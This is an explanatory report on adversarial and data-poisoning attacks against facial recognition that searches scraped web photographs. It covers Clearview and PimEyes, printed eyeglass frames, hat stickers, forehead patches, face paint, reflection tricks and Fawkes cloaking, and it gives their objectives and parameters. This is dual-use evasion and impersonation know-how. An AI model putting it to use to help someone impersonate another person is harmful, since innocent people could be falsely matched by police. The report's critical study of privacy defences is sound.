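# Adversarial Attacks and Data Poisoning Against Facial Recognition Built on Scraped Web Photographs

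## How face search over scraped photographs works and where it can be attacked

Facial recognition is the automated comparison of faces in images, usually to find out or confirm who somebody is. Modern systems use neural networks to turn each face into a list of numbers, and they treat two pictures as showing the same person when their lists are close enough. Border agencies, police forces, airlines and shops use it. Some services compare a face with billions of photographs that software has copied, or scraped, from public websites and social media, though almost none of the people in them agreed to this.

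People can make such systems fail on purpose. They can alter the picture used in a search, which is called an evasion attack. They can also tamper with the images the system learns from or compares against, which is called data poisoning. A burglar who wants to walk past a camera and a protester who wants to stay anonymous may use the same method, and the security literature calls both of them attackers. In *SoK*, a survey of tools against facial recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues treat the attacker as an ordinary person who wants to avoid recognition.

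### From a photograph to a ranked list

Facial recognition is used for verification and identification. Verification (1:1) checks a claimed identity, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored features before unlocking. Identification (1:N) searches a collection of N images for an unknown face. Searching scraped photographs is identification, and N can reach tens of billions.

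Suppose a shop's camera records a woman at the till and a detective submits one frame to a face search system. That frame is the probe, and the stored pictures the software compares it with are the gallery. The software first finds the faces in the frame and crops out hers (detection). A face that the detector misses never reaches the later steps. The software then rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit at standard positions (alignment).

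The aligned crop goes into the feature extractor, a neural network that outputs an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often 512 of them, that represents the face. Biometric Update's *How Clearview developed its method for fast search on an above-billion scale* (2023) describes the embeddings of Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face search to police, as abstract points that do not correspond to particular areas of the face. Press accounts tend to present the numbers as measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, but they can't be read that way. According to Wenger and colleagues, most current systems follow a method from 2015 that adds a term to the training objective to reward wide separation between different people, so pictures of one person end up near each other and far from pictures of anyone else.

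The operator has already run every gallery picture through the same extractor, so comparison is a matter of arithmetic. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a probe embedding p and a gallery embedding g,

s(p, g) = (p · g) / (‖p‖ ‖g‖),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lies near 0 when they are unrelated. The system sorts the gallery by s and declares a match wherever s exceeds a threshold that the operator has chosen.

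If a gallery holds three pictures, A, B and C, whose similarities to the probe are 0.72, 0.41 and 0.18, a search with a threshold of 0.5 returns only A. Whether that result is correct depends on who the woman in the probe is, which is information the system does not contain.

| Threshold | Returned | If only A shows her | If no picture shows her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | A and B | B is a false match | A and B are false matches |
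| 0.5 | A | no error | A is a false match |
| 0.8 | nothing | A is a false non-match | no error |

A false match declares two people the same, and a false non-match fails to connect two pictures of one person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so it cannot eliminate both. Suppose B shows the woman ten years younger and half turned away, while A shows a lookalike. The threshold of 0.5 then produces a false match with A and a false non-match with B. Some services also show the closest candidates whatever their scores, so A would top the list even if the woman had never appeared online. The more pictures a gallery holds, the closer the lookalikes at the top become.

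Attackers try to change these scores. A dodging attack pushes the 0.72 below the threshold, so that the system no longer recognises the woman. An impersonation attack raises somebody else's 0.18 above it.

Comparing the probe with every one of billions of pictures takes too long and costs too much. Clearview groups similar embeddings into what Terence Liu, its vice president for machine learning and research, calls buckets. An index picks the promising buckets for each probe, and the system searches only those. Liu told Biometric Update that the company had put this into service in April 2023, and Clearview claims that it cut computing costs by 80 percent and raised throughput tenfold. Pictures in the other buckets get no score, so in principle an attack that moves the probe's embedding far enough could make the search miss the true match before any threshold is applied.

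### Two uses for a scraped photograph

Scraped photographs have two separate uses, which public discussion often confuses. They can go into a training set, the labelled collection from which the feature extractor learns to tell faces apart, or into a gallery, which holds pictures of the people a search can find. The same picture may be used in both. Because the extractor is designed to embed faces it was not trained on, one gallery picture is enough to make a person findable. Users cannot find a person whose pictures helped train the extractor unless the gallery they search also contains a picture of her.

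Harvey writes in *Origins and Endpoints* that judging how similar one person is to another requires encoded knowledge of many identities, so training facial recognition takes millions of faces from millions of people. The web was the obvious source. The newsletter summary *Cutting corners to recognize faces* names Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007 with 13,000 images, as the first face dataset scraped from the web. After Facebook introduced DeepFace, a deep-learning model, in 2014, researchers collected tens of millions of images, too many for anyone to obtain consent for each picture or check each label.

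The best-known public sets of the following years were built in the same way. Their makers drew up a list of names, mostly of public figures, ran each name through an image search engine, kept the faces in the results and labelled them with the name. Microsoft researchers built MS-Celeb-1M this way in 2016, with about ten million images of some 100,000 people. Microsoft withdrew the set in 2019, but copies continued to circulate. The Visual Geometry Group at Oxford followed in 2018 with VGGFace2, which has 3.3 million images of roughly 9,000 people and was filtered more carefully. *WebFace260M* (2021) describes the largest public set of this kind. Its makers started from four million names and downloaded 260 million faces. They then used an automatic procedure, in which a model trained on the data helps to clean it, and report that this left 42 million faces of two million people, or about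 one in six of the faces downloaded. Search results are only a rough guide to who is in a picture, and anyone who can influence the results can also influence the labels.

Many operators never handle the training data. Wenger and colleagues note that large companies and government agencies often buy or license a finished extractor, because collecting and labelling millions of faces is expensive. Drawing on a report by the US Government Accountability Office, they say deployed systems are trained on a mixture of academic datasets, proprietary data and pictures scraped from social media. Gallery pictures come from the internet or from government files such as passport and driving-licence photographs. A police force may therefore not know what images its extractor was trained on, even if it knows its gallery well.

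### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Clearview is the clearest public example of the difference in scale between a training set and a gallery. In August 2022 its then chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told Biometric Update that the company's training set held 70 million images (*Clearview patent on method for scaling biometric training dataset gets US notice*). Five months earlier, the company had announced a gallery of more than 20 billion images (Biometric Update, *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*), at least 285 times the size of the training set.

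Clearview had about 3 billion images when the New York Times exposed the company in 2020. Liu wrote of 30 billion in April 2023, the Czech technology site Lupa.cz gives more than 60 billion as of May 2025, and the undated vendor profile in Police1's *Clearview AI* advertises "70+ billion facial images" from news media, mugshot sites, public social media and other open sources. Most of these figures are the company's own. They are counts of images, and the number of images per person may range from one to hundreds. Ton-That told FindBiometrics (*Clearview doesn’t know how many individuals are in its database*) that the company can't work out how many unique individuals the database contains because of the way it is set up.

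Only Clearview's customers can search its database. The company reported 3,100 law-enforcement clients in the United States in 2022, including the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and a settlement that year with the American Civil Liberties Union barred it from selling database access to most private buyers. A search returns matching pictures with links to where they appeared. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a tool that could then automatically research the person's background and associates, which would make a mistaken match more harmful.

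Clearview AI has disclosed more about its training than most companies. Liu and Ton-That told Biometric Update that it gathers images from public sources, groups them by person, removes duplicates and trains on the result. A useful group seems to need about five pictures. Each improved model then finds more pictures of the same people, including blurred ones and ones taken from odd angles, and these are added to the next round of training. Ton-That hoped to reach 200 million or even a billion faces. He also said that the training sets contain no personally identifiable information, which is hard to reconcile with a collection organised by person. In a press release about the same patent, Clearview AI claimed that most rival systems train on standard celebrity datasets. The claim comes from a competitor and without evidence, but it matters to anyone who wants to guess how a rival's extractor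 behaves.

PimEyes sells a similar service to the public. On its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, the company offers a search of "10+ billion images" with results in under five seconds, and gives its accuracy as 99.5 percent in one place and 98 percent in another. The news site netzpolitik.org found that German users pay 32.90 euros a month for up to 75 searches a day, in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (2026), an article on the European Union's so far unenforced ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping.

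How PimEyes works is in dispute. Its director, Giorgi Gobronidze, said in Biometric Update's *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025) that the service keeps 3.5 billion "photographic indexes" and does no biometric matching, but uses general visual properties such as shapes, colour profiles, contrast and focal length. The home page advertises face recognition and a much larger number of images, though one index entry may not correspond to one image. Lupa.cz and netzpolitik.org both say the service extracts and compares facial features in the ordinary way. British detectives found a fugitive, Richard Burrows, by uploading his mugshot to PimEyes and getting back a picture of his retirement celebration in Thailand. That result supports the two outlets' account, because two such photographs show the same face but have little in common in colour, lighting or lens.

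PimEyes's only promise about training data is that it never uses uploaded photographs to train models. This promise does not cover the pictures PimEyes collects from the web or identify which of them were used to train its current model.

### Perturbations, transfer and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to alter a model's output, that can be too faint to notice. A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, a common input size, consists of 37,632 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a barely visible amount shifts the similarity to gallery picture A by only 0.00001. Random changes to all of them would mostly cancel, typically shifting the total by about 0.002. But an attacker who knows which direction lowers the similarity for each number can make the changes add up to about 0.38, reducing the 0.72 similarity in the earlier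 example to 0.34. Real networks are not this linear, so attack programs apply the same principle in many small steps, recomputing the directions after each one.

If f is the extractor, x the image and δ the perturbation, a dodging attack looks for the δ that minimizes s(f(x + δ), g) while keeping every entry of δ within a limit ε. An impersonation attack sets g to the embedding of the person being imitated and maximizes s. Attacks worn on the face limit the area of the perturbation instead of the size of its entries, because a camera would not capture a faint pattern.

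Finding the right directions requires the network's architecture and the millions of numerical weights that training has set. An attacker who has these works in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks them and can at best submit pictures and watch the results. Anyone with a subscription to PimEyes can search with an altered photograph and see whether it still turns up the originals, although the company analyses search patterns and had blocked more than 150 accounts for breaking its terms by mid-2025. Ordinary people cannot query Clearview.

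The remaining option is transfer, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and hopes that it also works on the target. It often does, because networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to learn similar features, but it usually works less well than on the surrogate. Public training sets make it easier to build a surrogate that resembles commercial systems trained on the same celebrities. An extractor trained on 70 million privately gathered images may resemble that surrogate less, and only experiments can show how much less. Until somebody tests an attack on Clearview, its success rate on a surrogate is weak evidence that it works there.

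### Who acts last

Wenger and colleagues divide facial recognition into five stages and find tools that target each one. Some tools are meant to keep pictures out of the system by blocking scrapers or hiding the face from the detector. This report is mainly about attacks that let the picture in but make it misleading. These attacks can target the probe, the photograph a person posts, the training set or the gallery. The order in which the two sides act depends on the target, which matters because whoever acts last can adapt to what the other side has already done.

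An attacker who targets the probe acts after the operator has trained the extractor, filled the gallery and fixed the threshold, so an attacker who knows the system can fit a disguise to it. This advantage is temporary if the operator keeps the footage, because the operator can search the same frame again later with a better extractor, and a detective can examine it by eye.

A cloak is a small perturbation added to a photograph and meant to prevent later recognition. People must choose the cloak before they upload the photograph, and they cannot change it in copies the operator has already made. The operator can run those copies through any extractor developed later, and may also have other pictures of the same person. Wenger and colleagues rank images of people by how much control those people have over them. They place people's own social media posts only at the middle level, and pictures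 posted by friends, taken by surveillance cameras or held in government databases lower still. Their survey also assumes that the operator works at scale and is not looking for a particular person, since one who was would have easier ways to find her.

Attackers must insert poisoned images before training starts, so here too the operator can respond afterwards by cleaning the data, discarding it or training differently. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the extractor learns from such images. It does nothing until somebody shows the trigger pattern to the camera, so the attacker can act again after training. An operator who licensed the extractor may have had no chance to respond, because the vendor was responsible for cleaning the data.

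The attacker and the operator of a scraped gallery can each respond to what the other does. Because the gallery keeps growing, an attacker can study an extractor already in service and then post a picture where the crawler will find it. The operator can inspect new entries and, after switching to a new extractor, must recompute every embedding, which may undo an attack made to fit the old one. Wenger and colleagues report that operators often add a probe picture to the gallery after a search has identified it, and cite US border authorities, who add photographs of arriving foreign travellers to a larger government database. A person who once passed as somebody else could therefore leave a picture on file under the other person's name, and later searches would compare new faces with it.

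## Printed eyeglass frames and other attacks worn on the face

An attacker standing in front of a camera can change the scene but not the image file. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues succeeded in every attempt at dodging and impersonation when they could edit the whole face digitally, changing each pixel by an average of 1.7 units. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, enough to obscure such small changes. They therefore put the whole perturbation on eyeglass frames. The frames cover only about 6.5 percent of the face image, but their colours can be strong, and because many people wear glasses, the wearer can plausibly deny that they are a disguise.

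### Computing the pattern

The networks in this experiment are classifiers. A classifier assigns a probability to each person on a fixed list and outputs the person with the highest probability. It has no gallery, and unless the operator sets a threshold, it will identify even a stranger's photograph as someone on the list.

Let f(x) be the probabilities for image x, and f_c(x) the one for person c. Sharif and colleagues measure how far the network is from answering "c" with the loss

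L(f(x), c) = −log( exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) ),

where the sum runs over everyone on the list. The loss is small when the network attributes the image to c and larger when it does not. To impersonate a target t, the attacker looks for the pattern r that minimizes L(f(x + r), t). To dodge, an attacker who is on the list as a looks for the r that maximizes L(f(x + r), a). Dodging is easier, since any other name will do.

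A program finds the pattern by gradient descent, the small-step search described earlier. It starts with frames of one solid colour and takes up to 300 steps. At each step it shifts the frames by up to three pixels and tilts them by up to four degrees, because real glasses don't always sit in exactly the same place.

A pattern that works on one digital photograph may fail on the next one, or on paper. The full objective therefore adds up the loss over a set X of photographs of the wearer and includes two penalties:

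minimize over r: Σ_{x∈X} L(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r).

TV, the total variation, compares each pixel with two of its neighbours:

TV(r) = Σ_{i,j} √( (r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})² ).

Total variation (TV) is low when colours change gradually. The attack penalizes high TV because cameras do not reliably capture abrupt jumps between adjacent pixels, and because smooth patches look more natural. The non-printability score (NPS) penalizes colours that the printer cannot produce. For a single pixel, it is the product of the distances between the pixel's colour and each of 30 printable colours, so it is zero when the pixel matches any of them. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties. Computing a pattern took up to 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing one cost about 22 cents.

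### Three wearers and two short lists

Sharif and colleagues started from a public network trained on 2.6 million images of 2,622 celebrities. They kept most of it as a feature extractor and trained new final layers to recognize the people on each of two lists. One list had ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. The other had 143, three of the researchers and 140 celebrities. The same three researchers wore the glasses, and they had to be on the lists because a person can only dodge a network trained to recognize them.

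The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Without glasses, both networks identified them correctly in every photograph. With dodging frames, all three avoided recognition by the 143-person network in every photograph, and by the ten-person network in 100, 97 and 80 percent of photographs. The 80 percent result was for the paper's first author, who needed larger frames that covered 10 percent of the image because frames of the usual size had failed completely. He was the only person with glasses in the ten-person training set, so the network may have learned to associate glasses with him.

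The researchers chose the impersonation targets at random. They also counted how many successful attempts would remain if an operator discarded answers scoring below 0.85 for the small network and 0.90 for the large one.

| Wearer | Target | People on the list | Classified as the target | Also above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third author | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 88% | 48% |
| Second author | First author | 10 | 88% | 75% |
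| First author | Clive Owen | 10 | 16% | 0% |
| Third author | John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Second author | Colin Powell | 143 | 16% | 0% |
| First author | Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

Six pairs are too few for an average to mean much. Some faces are apparently hard for some people to imitate, and an attacker who needs to pass as one particular person may have trouble imitating that person's face.

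The main limits of the experiment are the short lists and the white-box access. On a list of ten, dodging succeeds if any of the other nine names ranks first. A search of scraped photographs compares the probe with pictures of the wearer, perhaps dozens of them, and the glasses would have to push every one below the threshold or far down the ranking. The control is also incomplete because the unattacked photographs show the wearers without glasses, so the effect of the computed pattern can't be separated from the effect of wearing large frames.

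Sharif and colleagues attacked one commercial service, Face++, which sells face recognition over the internet, but used edited image files. They trained Face++ on the same ten people and pasted glasses into photographs. For each query, the service returned its three most probable names with confidence scores, which a search program used to improve the glasses. Four impersonations succeeded in all three runs, after 25 to 134 queries on average. Rate limits offer little protection against so few queries. But the method works only if the target appears among the top three names, or can be reached by first impersonating other people who do, which is much easier with ten people than with a gallery of billions.

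### Moving heads, changing light and other models

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, the same team (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) added the control missing from its 2016 study by pasting ordinary-looking glasses, with no attack in them, onto test images. A network trained to recognize 143 people, built on the same extractor as before, misclassified 27 percent of these images, and a ten-person network misclassified 8 percent. Some of the dodging in 2016 may therefore have needed no optimization, though 27 percent is far below 100. The error rates fell to 5 and 3 percent after the researchers added pictures with glasses to the training data.

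The new method trains another network, the generator, to draw frames that resemble real eyewear designs and make the recognizer fail. To handle head movement, the researchers photographed each wearer 45 times in different poses. Each wore 3D-printed frames with green marker dots, which a program used to place the pattern at the right angle in every picture. To handle changing light, the researchers fitted formulas for how the printed colours shift as a room gets brighter or darker, and included these in the optimization.

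The same three people then tried both methods on four networks, two of them based on OpenFace, a much smaller open-source extractor. While they moved their heads, the new glasses dodged recognition in 97 percent of video frames, against 67 percent for the 2016 method. Impersonation succeeded in 70 percent of frames with the new glasses and 31 percent with the older method. The impersonation rates are somewhat inflated, because when a target proved too difficult the researchers picked another at random, up to four in one case. Under light levels ranging from a dim corridor to a bright shop, dodging succeeded in 96 percent of frames and impersonation in 61 percent. Without the light formulas, the first author's dodging rate dropped from 88 to 40 percent.

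The wearer still had to roughly face the camera. Against the networks with the older extractor, turning the head ten degrees to the side cut the odds of success by nearly half. On the street, the wearer may not know where the camera is.

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether glasses made for one network would work on another. Among video frames that had dodged the older extractor, 44 to 52 percent also dodged OpenFace, but only 20 to 28 percent transferred in the opposite direction. Some of this apparent transfer was ordinary recognition error. With ordinary glasses, the ten-person OpenFace network made errors on 14 percent of images and the 143-person network on 22 percent. The 143-person network also misidentified about one in seven unaltered photographs.

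In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) attacked a model that compares face embeddings rather than one that chooses from a short list of people. The model was ArcFace, which they considered the best public face recognition model of the time, and the attack used a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat. Their program bends the sticker's image along a parabola to imitate the curve of the hat and projects it onto a photograph of the wearer. It then adjusts the sticker to minimize the cosine similarity to another picture of the same person, plus a total-variation penalty. Evading a gallery search involves the same objective of reducing similarity, but the attack is still white-box.

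Ten people aged 5 to 36 tried the sticker, and each also posed in the hat without it, so the hat's own effect can be subtracted. The sticker usually lowered the similarity score by more than 0.5. Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate because it depends on the threshold, but they put plausible thresholds for ArcFace between 0.328 and 0.823. Only one of the ten attacks left a similarity above 0.2, so at least nine would have prevented a match at any threshold in that range. Four of the ten people also posed with their heads tilted and turned and in different lighting. The attack still worked, but it grew weaker as the head leaned back. It was also weaker against other models.

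When attackers can't see the model they are targeting, knowing its architecture helps them significantly more than knowing its training data, according to *FACESEC*, a study of five face recognition systems. If that holds for commercial products, Clearview's undisclosed network design protects it more than its private collection of training images does. No one has published a test of the worn attacks described here against Clearview or PimEyes. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) does describe a study that included a commercial system. Researchers projected patterns of light onto the attacker's face and, in tests with 50 subjects, found two open-source systems and the commercial one vulnerable.

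### A patch on the forehead

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey, symmetrical rectangle worn on the forehead, called GaP, for Gaussian Patch. It is meant to work for any wearer and to be designed without access to a network's weights. The program starts with a blank patch and tries adding soft-edged blobs at random. After each batch of trials, it uses an ArcFace model to measure how similar the patched face still is to pictures of the same person, keeps the blob that lowered the score most, and repeats the process.

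This takes between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, which is a lot if the service limits how often customers can query it. Microsoft's Azure Face allows 20 transactions a minute on its free tier, so 10,000 would take more than eight hours. The attacker can avoid the limit by computing the patch on a public model and relying on it to transfer to the service's model. Kaznacheev and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by trying the finished patch on FaceNet, a Google design from 2015 that their program had never queried.

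In edited photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, the patch pushed 81 percent of same-person pairs below ArcFace's threshold and 86 percent below FaceNet's. A simpler, unoptimized patch, a forehead cut from a stranger's photograph, defeated FaceNet in 68 percent of cases but ArcFace in only 6 percent. Most of the apparent transfer to FaceNet may therefore be due to its sensitivity to any other person's forehead.

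For the physical test, ten people wore printed patches and walked towards a camera indoors and in daylight, moving their heads naturally within 15 degrees. The researchers added ten reference pictures of each person to public face datasets, then searched those datasets for the wearers. This was a dodging test, so an attack succeeded if the system named somebody else.

ArcFace misidentified people wearing the patch in 63 to 72 percent of video frames, and FaceNet did so in 92 to 99 percent. Kaznacheev and colleagues report no error rate for the same people without a patch, so it is unclear how often FaceNet would have been wrong anyway. ArcFace still identified the right person in about a third of the frames, and an operator with the whole video may need only one of them. The researchers tested no commercial system, and they concede that a human observer would probably notice the patch.

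Almost all the effect comes from a strip just above the eyebrows. When the researchers trimmed the patch there, it nearly stopped working, while trimming it at the hairline made little difference. Komkov and Petiushko had similarly noticed that the sticker on the hat worked better the lower it sat, and that the patterns their program produced tended to look like raised eyebrows.

### Face paint

Glasses and patches need to be printed and to fit well. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that anyone could paint on their face. They limited the design to stripes or chevrons defined by a few numbers for width, angle and colour. A program adjusts these numbers to reduce the similarity between painted and unpainted faces, producing one design for all wearers. The Luxembourg Army funded the research. The team also computed versions restricted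 to a set palette, with military use among the possible applications.

They then painted 20 volunteers, spending five to ten minutes on each pattern, and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. Each volunteer posed without paint, with a random pattern and with two optimized ones. The random pattern was a control for the effect of paint by itself. Ten recognition models compared pictures of the same person, and the table gives the share of correct results for five of the models and the average for all ten.

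| Recognition model | No paint | Random pattern | Best optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

On average, the error rate rose from 0.5 percent to about 20 percent, and random paint accounts for about five points of that. The effect varied widely between models. The attack defeated one version of FaceNet about half the time but hardly affected IResNet18. Borsukiewicz and colleagues stress that transformers, a newer type of network, and the larger IResNets held up well, but IResNet18, the smallest of its family, did best of all. FaceNet was also easy to fool with the forehead patch, so an attack's success mainly against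 FaceNet is weak evidence that it would work on current systems.

The study also directly compares simulated patterns with painted ones, which is rare. Before painting anyone, the researchers used an image generator to add the patterns to photographs. With the best pattern, the ten models recognized an average of 26 percent of the faces in the edited photographs, but 80 percent when the pattern was painted on real skin. The patterns ranked in the same order in both tests, but the simulation greatly exaggerated their effect, which is a reason to discount attacks tested only on edited images.

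This was also a dodging experiment, and it did not systematically test a commercial system. Several volunteers said they could not unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID while wearing an optimized pattern, but the paper gives no count of attempts or failures. It suggests that Face ID uses a strict threshold and that the paint might work better against huge galleries, where people are harder to tell apart. The study's unusually good lighting and image quality also helped the recognizers. On the other hand, a detective reading down a list of candidates can accept a match below the threshold.

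### A reflected face in front of the camera

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, place the disguise in the space between the camera and the face. They use Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion from the 19th century. A sheet of glass stands at an angle in front of the camera, which records the face behind the glass and, as a faint reflection on it, a second face shown on a tablet. If R is the share of light that the glass reflects, the camera records

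I_captured = (1 − R) · I_face + R · I_ghost.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka estimate R at about 9 percent, so when both faces are equally bright, the reflected one contributes only about 9 percent of the light in the picture. The two contribute about equally when the reflected face is ten times brighter, which was the strongest setting in the experiment.

The paper claims that this simple apparatus fools recognition, antispoofing and the detection of morphs (blended portraits) all at once, but its results support a much weaker claim. The researchers displayed the "attacker's" face on a laptop screen instead of using living people, and they tested five open-source recognition models but no commercial system. The test data covered 100 identities and 8,482 video frames. Without the reflection, four of the models recognized every face the camera recaptured from the screen, and the fifth, MagFace, missed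 15 percent.

At a threshold where 5 percent of unrelated pairs match, ArcFace accepted 33 percent of the attack frames as somebody else. In most of these frames it matched an uninvolved third person rather than either of the two faces in the picture. It matched the face on the tablet in only 7 percent of frames, and the highest rate for any of the five models was 9.3 percent. At a threshold where 1 percent of unrelated pairs match, ArcFace never matched the intended target. The matches to third persons are hard to interpret because, at a false match rate of 5 percent, a picture compared with 98 uninvolved people should match about five of them even without an attack.

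The method occasionally works for impersonation. For dodging, the paper reports success rates of 35 to 45 percent, although its written definition of this rate does not match its formula. Depending on the model, 37 to 62 percent of the frames still matched the original person at the looser threshold.

The antispoofing result is the weakest of the three. At full attack strength, the three programs tested accepted between 80 and 95 percent of frames as live. But they accepted 90 to 95 percent with no reflection, even though the camera in those frames was filming a laptop screen, which antispoofing should reject. For two of the programs, adding the reflection made acceptance less likely. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that human subjects would not have changed their conclusions, but these figures do not show what would happen with a live face behind the glass.

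The morph detectors missed 16 to 61 percent of attack frames at a setting that wrongly flags 3 percent of genuine pictures. The researchers trained these detectors themselves because they could not obtain existing ones. On ordinary digital morphs, two of the four detectors missed nothing and one missed everything, so their performance varies too much to say whether the reflection is especially hard to detect. The paper reports separate rates for recognition, antispoofing and morph detection, but not how often frames passed all three checks as the intended target.

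### Patterned clothing

Shoppers in 2026 can also buy clothes with patterns meant to confuse cameras. Whether such a garment helps against face search depends on which program the pattern disrupts. Several published patterns attack a person detector, a program that draws a box around every human figure in an image without identifying the person. Komkov and Petiushko cite an early example, an attack on the widely used detector YOLOv2. If the attack succeeds, the box disappears, and software that counts visitors or starts recording when somebody walks by may fail to react.

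A face match doesn't need the person detector's box. The feature extractor receives only the cropped face, so a pattern on a jumper cannot change the similarity to any gallery picture. Even if the woman at the till in the earlier example wore a garment that hid her from every person detector in the shop, the detective's search would return the same candidates. The garment would protect her only if the shop's system looked for faces solely inside the detector's boxes, or if it saved footage only when the detector found a person.

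A pattern that defeated the face detector would stop the search. Sharif and colleagues tried this in 2016 on the Viola-Jones detector, then the most common one. It runs each part of an image through a series of simple tests and discards it at the first failure, so an attacker only has to make the face fail one test. They succeeded with 19 of 20 photographs, and with all 20 after adding accessories such as a wig, a winter hat and bright contact lenses. They tested only edited images, with the changes on and around the face. Kaznacheev and colleagues and Borsukiewicz and colleagues use newer detectors based on neural networks.

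Clothing can matter more in re-identification than in face recognition, because re-identification software follows a person from one camera to the next by overall appearance. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* lists physical attacks on the two tasks separately. Even with re-identification, a loud pattern may make the wearer easier for a human operator to follow.

A video in which the box around a wearer flickers and vanishes therefore shows only how one person detector performed at one distance and in one light. To support a promise of protection from facial recognition, a seller would have to photograph the same people with and without the garment, search the same gallery with both sets of pictures, and report how often the search returned the right person. Borsukiewicz and colleagues, who ran that kind of comparison for face paint, say that in most situations covering the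 face would be simpler and give stronger anonymity.

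## Fawkes and LowKey: altering photographs before they are posted

Printed glasses and forehead patches work only while somebody wears them. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a program, written at the University of Chicago, that instead alters a person's photographs before she posts them, so she doesn't have to wear anything. The alteration is called a cloak. If an operator has scraped only cloaked pictures of her, its system is built on misleading images of her face and should fail to recognize her on camera.

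Shan and colleagues argue that people need a defence they can apply themselves, because companies such as Clearview collect pictures without asking. They object to attacks that use worn accessories because the accessories are conspicuous and an operator can defeat them by updating the model. A cloak requires only a laptop and a publicly available feature extractor. Similar earlier poisoning attacks made a model misread one picture chosen in advance, whereas a cloak should work for every later picture of the same person. The operator also gets little warning, because the model still recognizes everybody else and even recognizes the user in her cloaked pictures.

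### Computing a cloak

Let f be the extractor, x a photograph of the user and δ the cloak. The ideal cloak moves the embedding as far as possible:

maximize over δ: Dist(f(x), f(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ.

Dist is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. |δ| is the visible change, which Fawkes measures with DSSIM, an index of structural difference that is 0 for identical images. Shan and colleagues set the budget ρ to 0.007 in most of their experiments and consider a change of that size barely detectable.

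In practice the program gives the search a destination. It takes a number of people from a public face dataset, averages the embeddings of each person's pictures, and picks as the target T the person whose average is furthest from the user's photographs. It then pairs each photograph x with a picture x_T of the target and solves

minimize over δ: Dist(f(x_T), f(x + δ)) + λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0).

The second term is zero while the cloak stays within the budget and grows once it exceeds it, at a rate set by λ. Moving towards a distant target also moves the embedding away from the user, because of the triangle inequality:

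Dist(f(x), f(x + δ)) ≥ Dist(f(x), f(x_T)) − Dist(f(x_T), f(x + δ)).

If the target is 10 units from the user's photograph and the cloaked version ends up within 2 units of the target, the embedding has moved at least 8 units. Using a target also keeps the program from producing extreme embeddings that an operator could easily spot. Each photograph gets a different cloak, which makes the cloaks harder to find and remove.

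### An example with angles

Suppose every embedding had only two numbers and the same length. Each picture would correspond to a direction, and the cosine similarity of two pictures would be the cosine of the angle between them. The clean photographs of the woman at the till are at about 15°, and the target for her cloaks is at 170°. The budget is too small to move her pictures that far, so the cloaked pictures are at 120°. A stranger in the gallery is at 50°. The shop's camera records her face without a cloak, which gives a probe at 10°.

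| Picture | Direction | Angle to the probe | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her photograph without a cloak | 15° | 5° | 0.996 |
| The stranger | 50° | 40° | 0.766 |
| Her photograph with a cloak | 120° | 110° | −0.342 |
| The target | 170° | 160° | −0.940 |

If the gallery holds only her cloaked pictures, the stranger ranks first, and at a threshold of 0.5 the system falsely matches her to him. This happens whether or not the target is in the gallery. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and most strangers score near 0 in them, so a system with a threshold would often return nobody. A service that always shows its closest candidates would still show somebody else, and the police may then question that person.

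The cloak fails if the numbers change slightly. If a friend posts one uncloaked picture of her, it scores 0.996 and she ranks first again. If the operator's extractor reacts weakly to the cloak and places her cloaked pictures at 40°, they score 0.866 and rank above the stranger. She also ranks first if the only other person in the gallery is at 220°, because he scores −0.866, although a threshold would then prevent a match.

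### What the 2020 experiments found

Shan and colleagues trained four extractors, using two network designs and two scraped datasets, VGGFace2 and CASIA-WebFace. In most tests, the operator took a trained extractor and trained a new final layer to name people from a list of either 65 or several hundred public figures. One person on the list had cloaked all of their pictures used for training. The protection rate is the share of that person's uncloaked photographs that the model attributed to somebody else.

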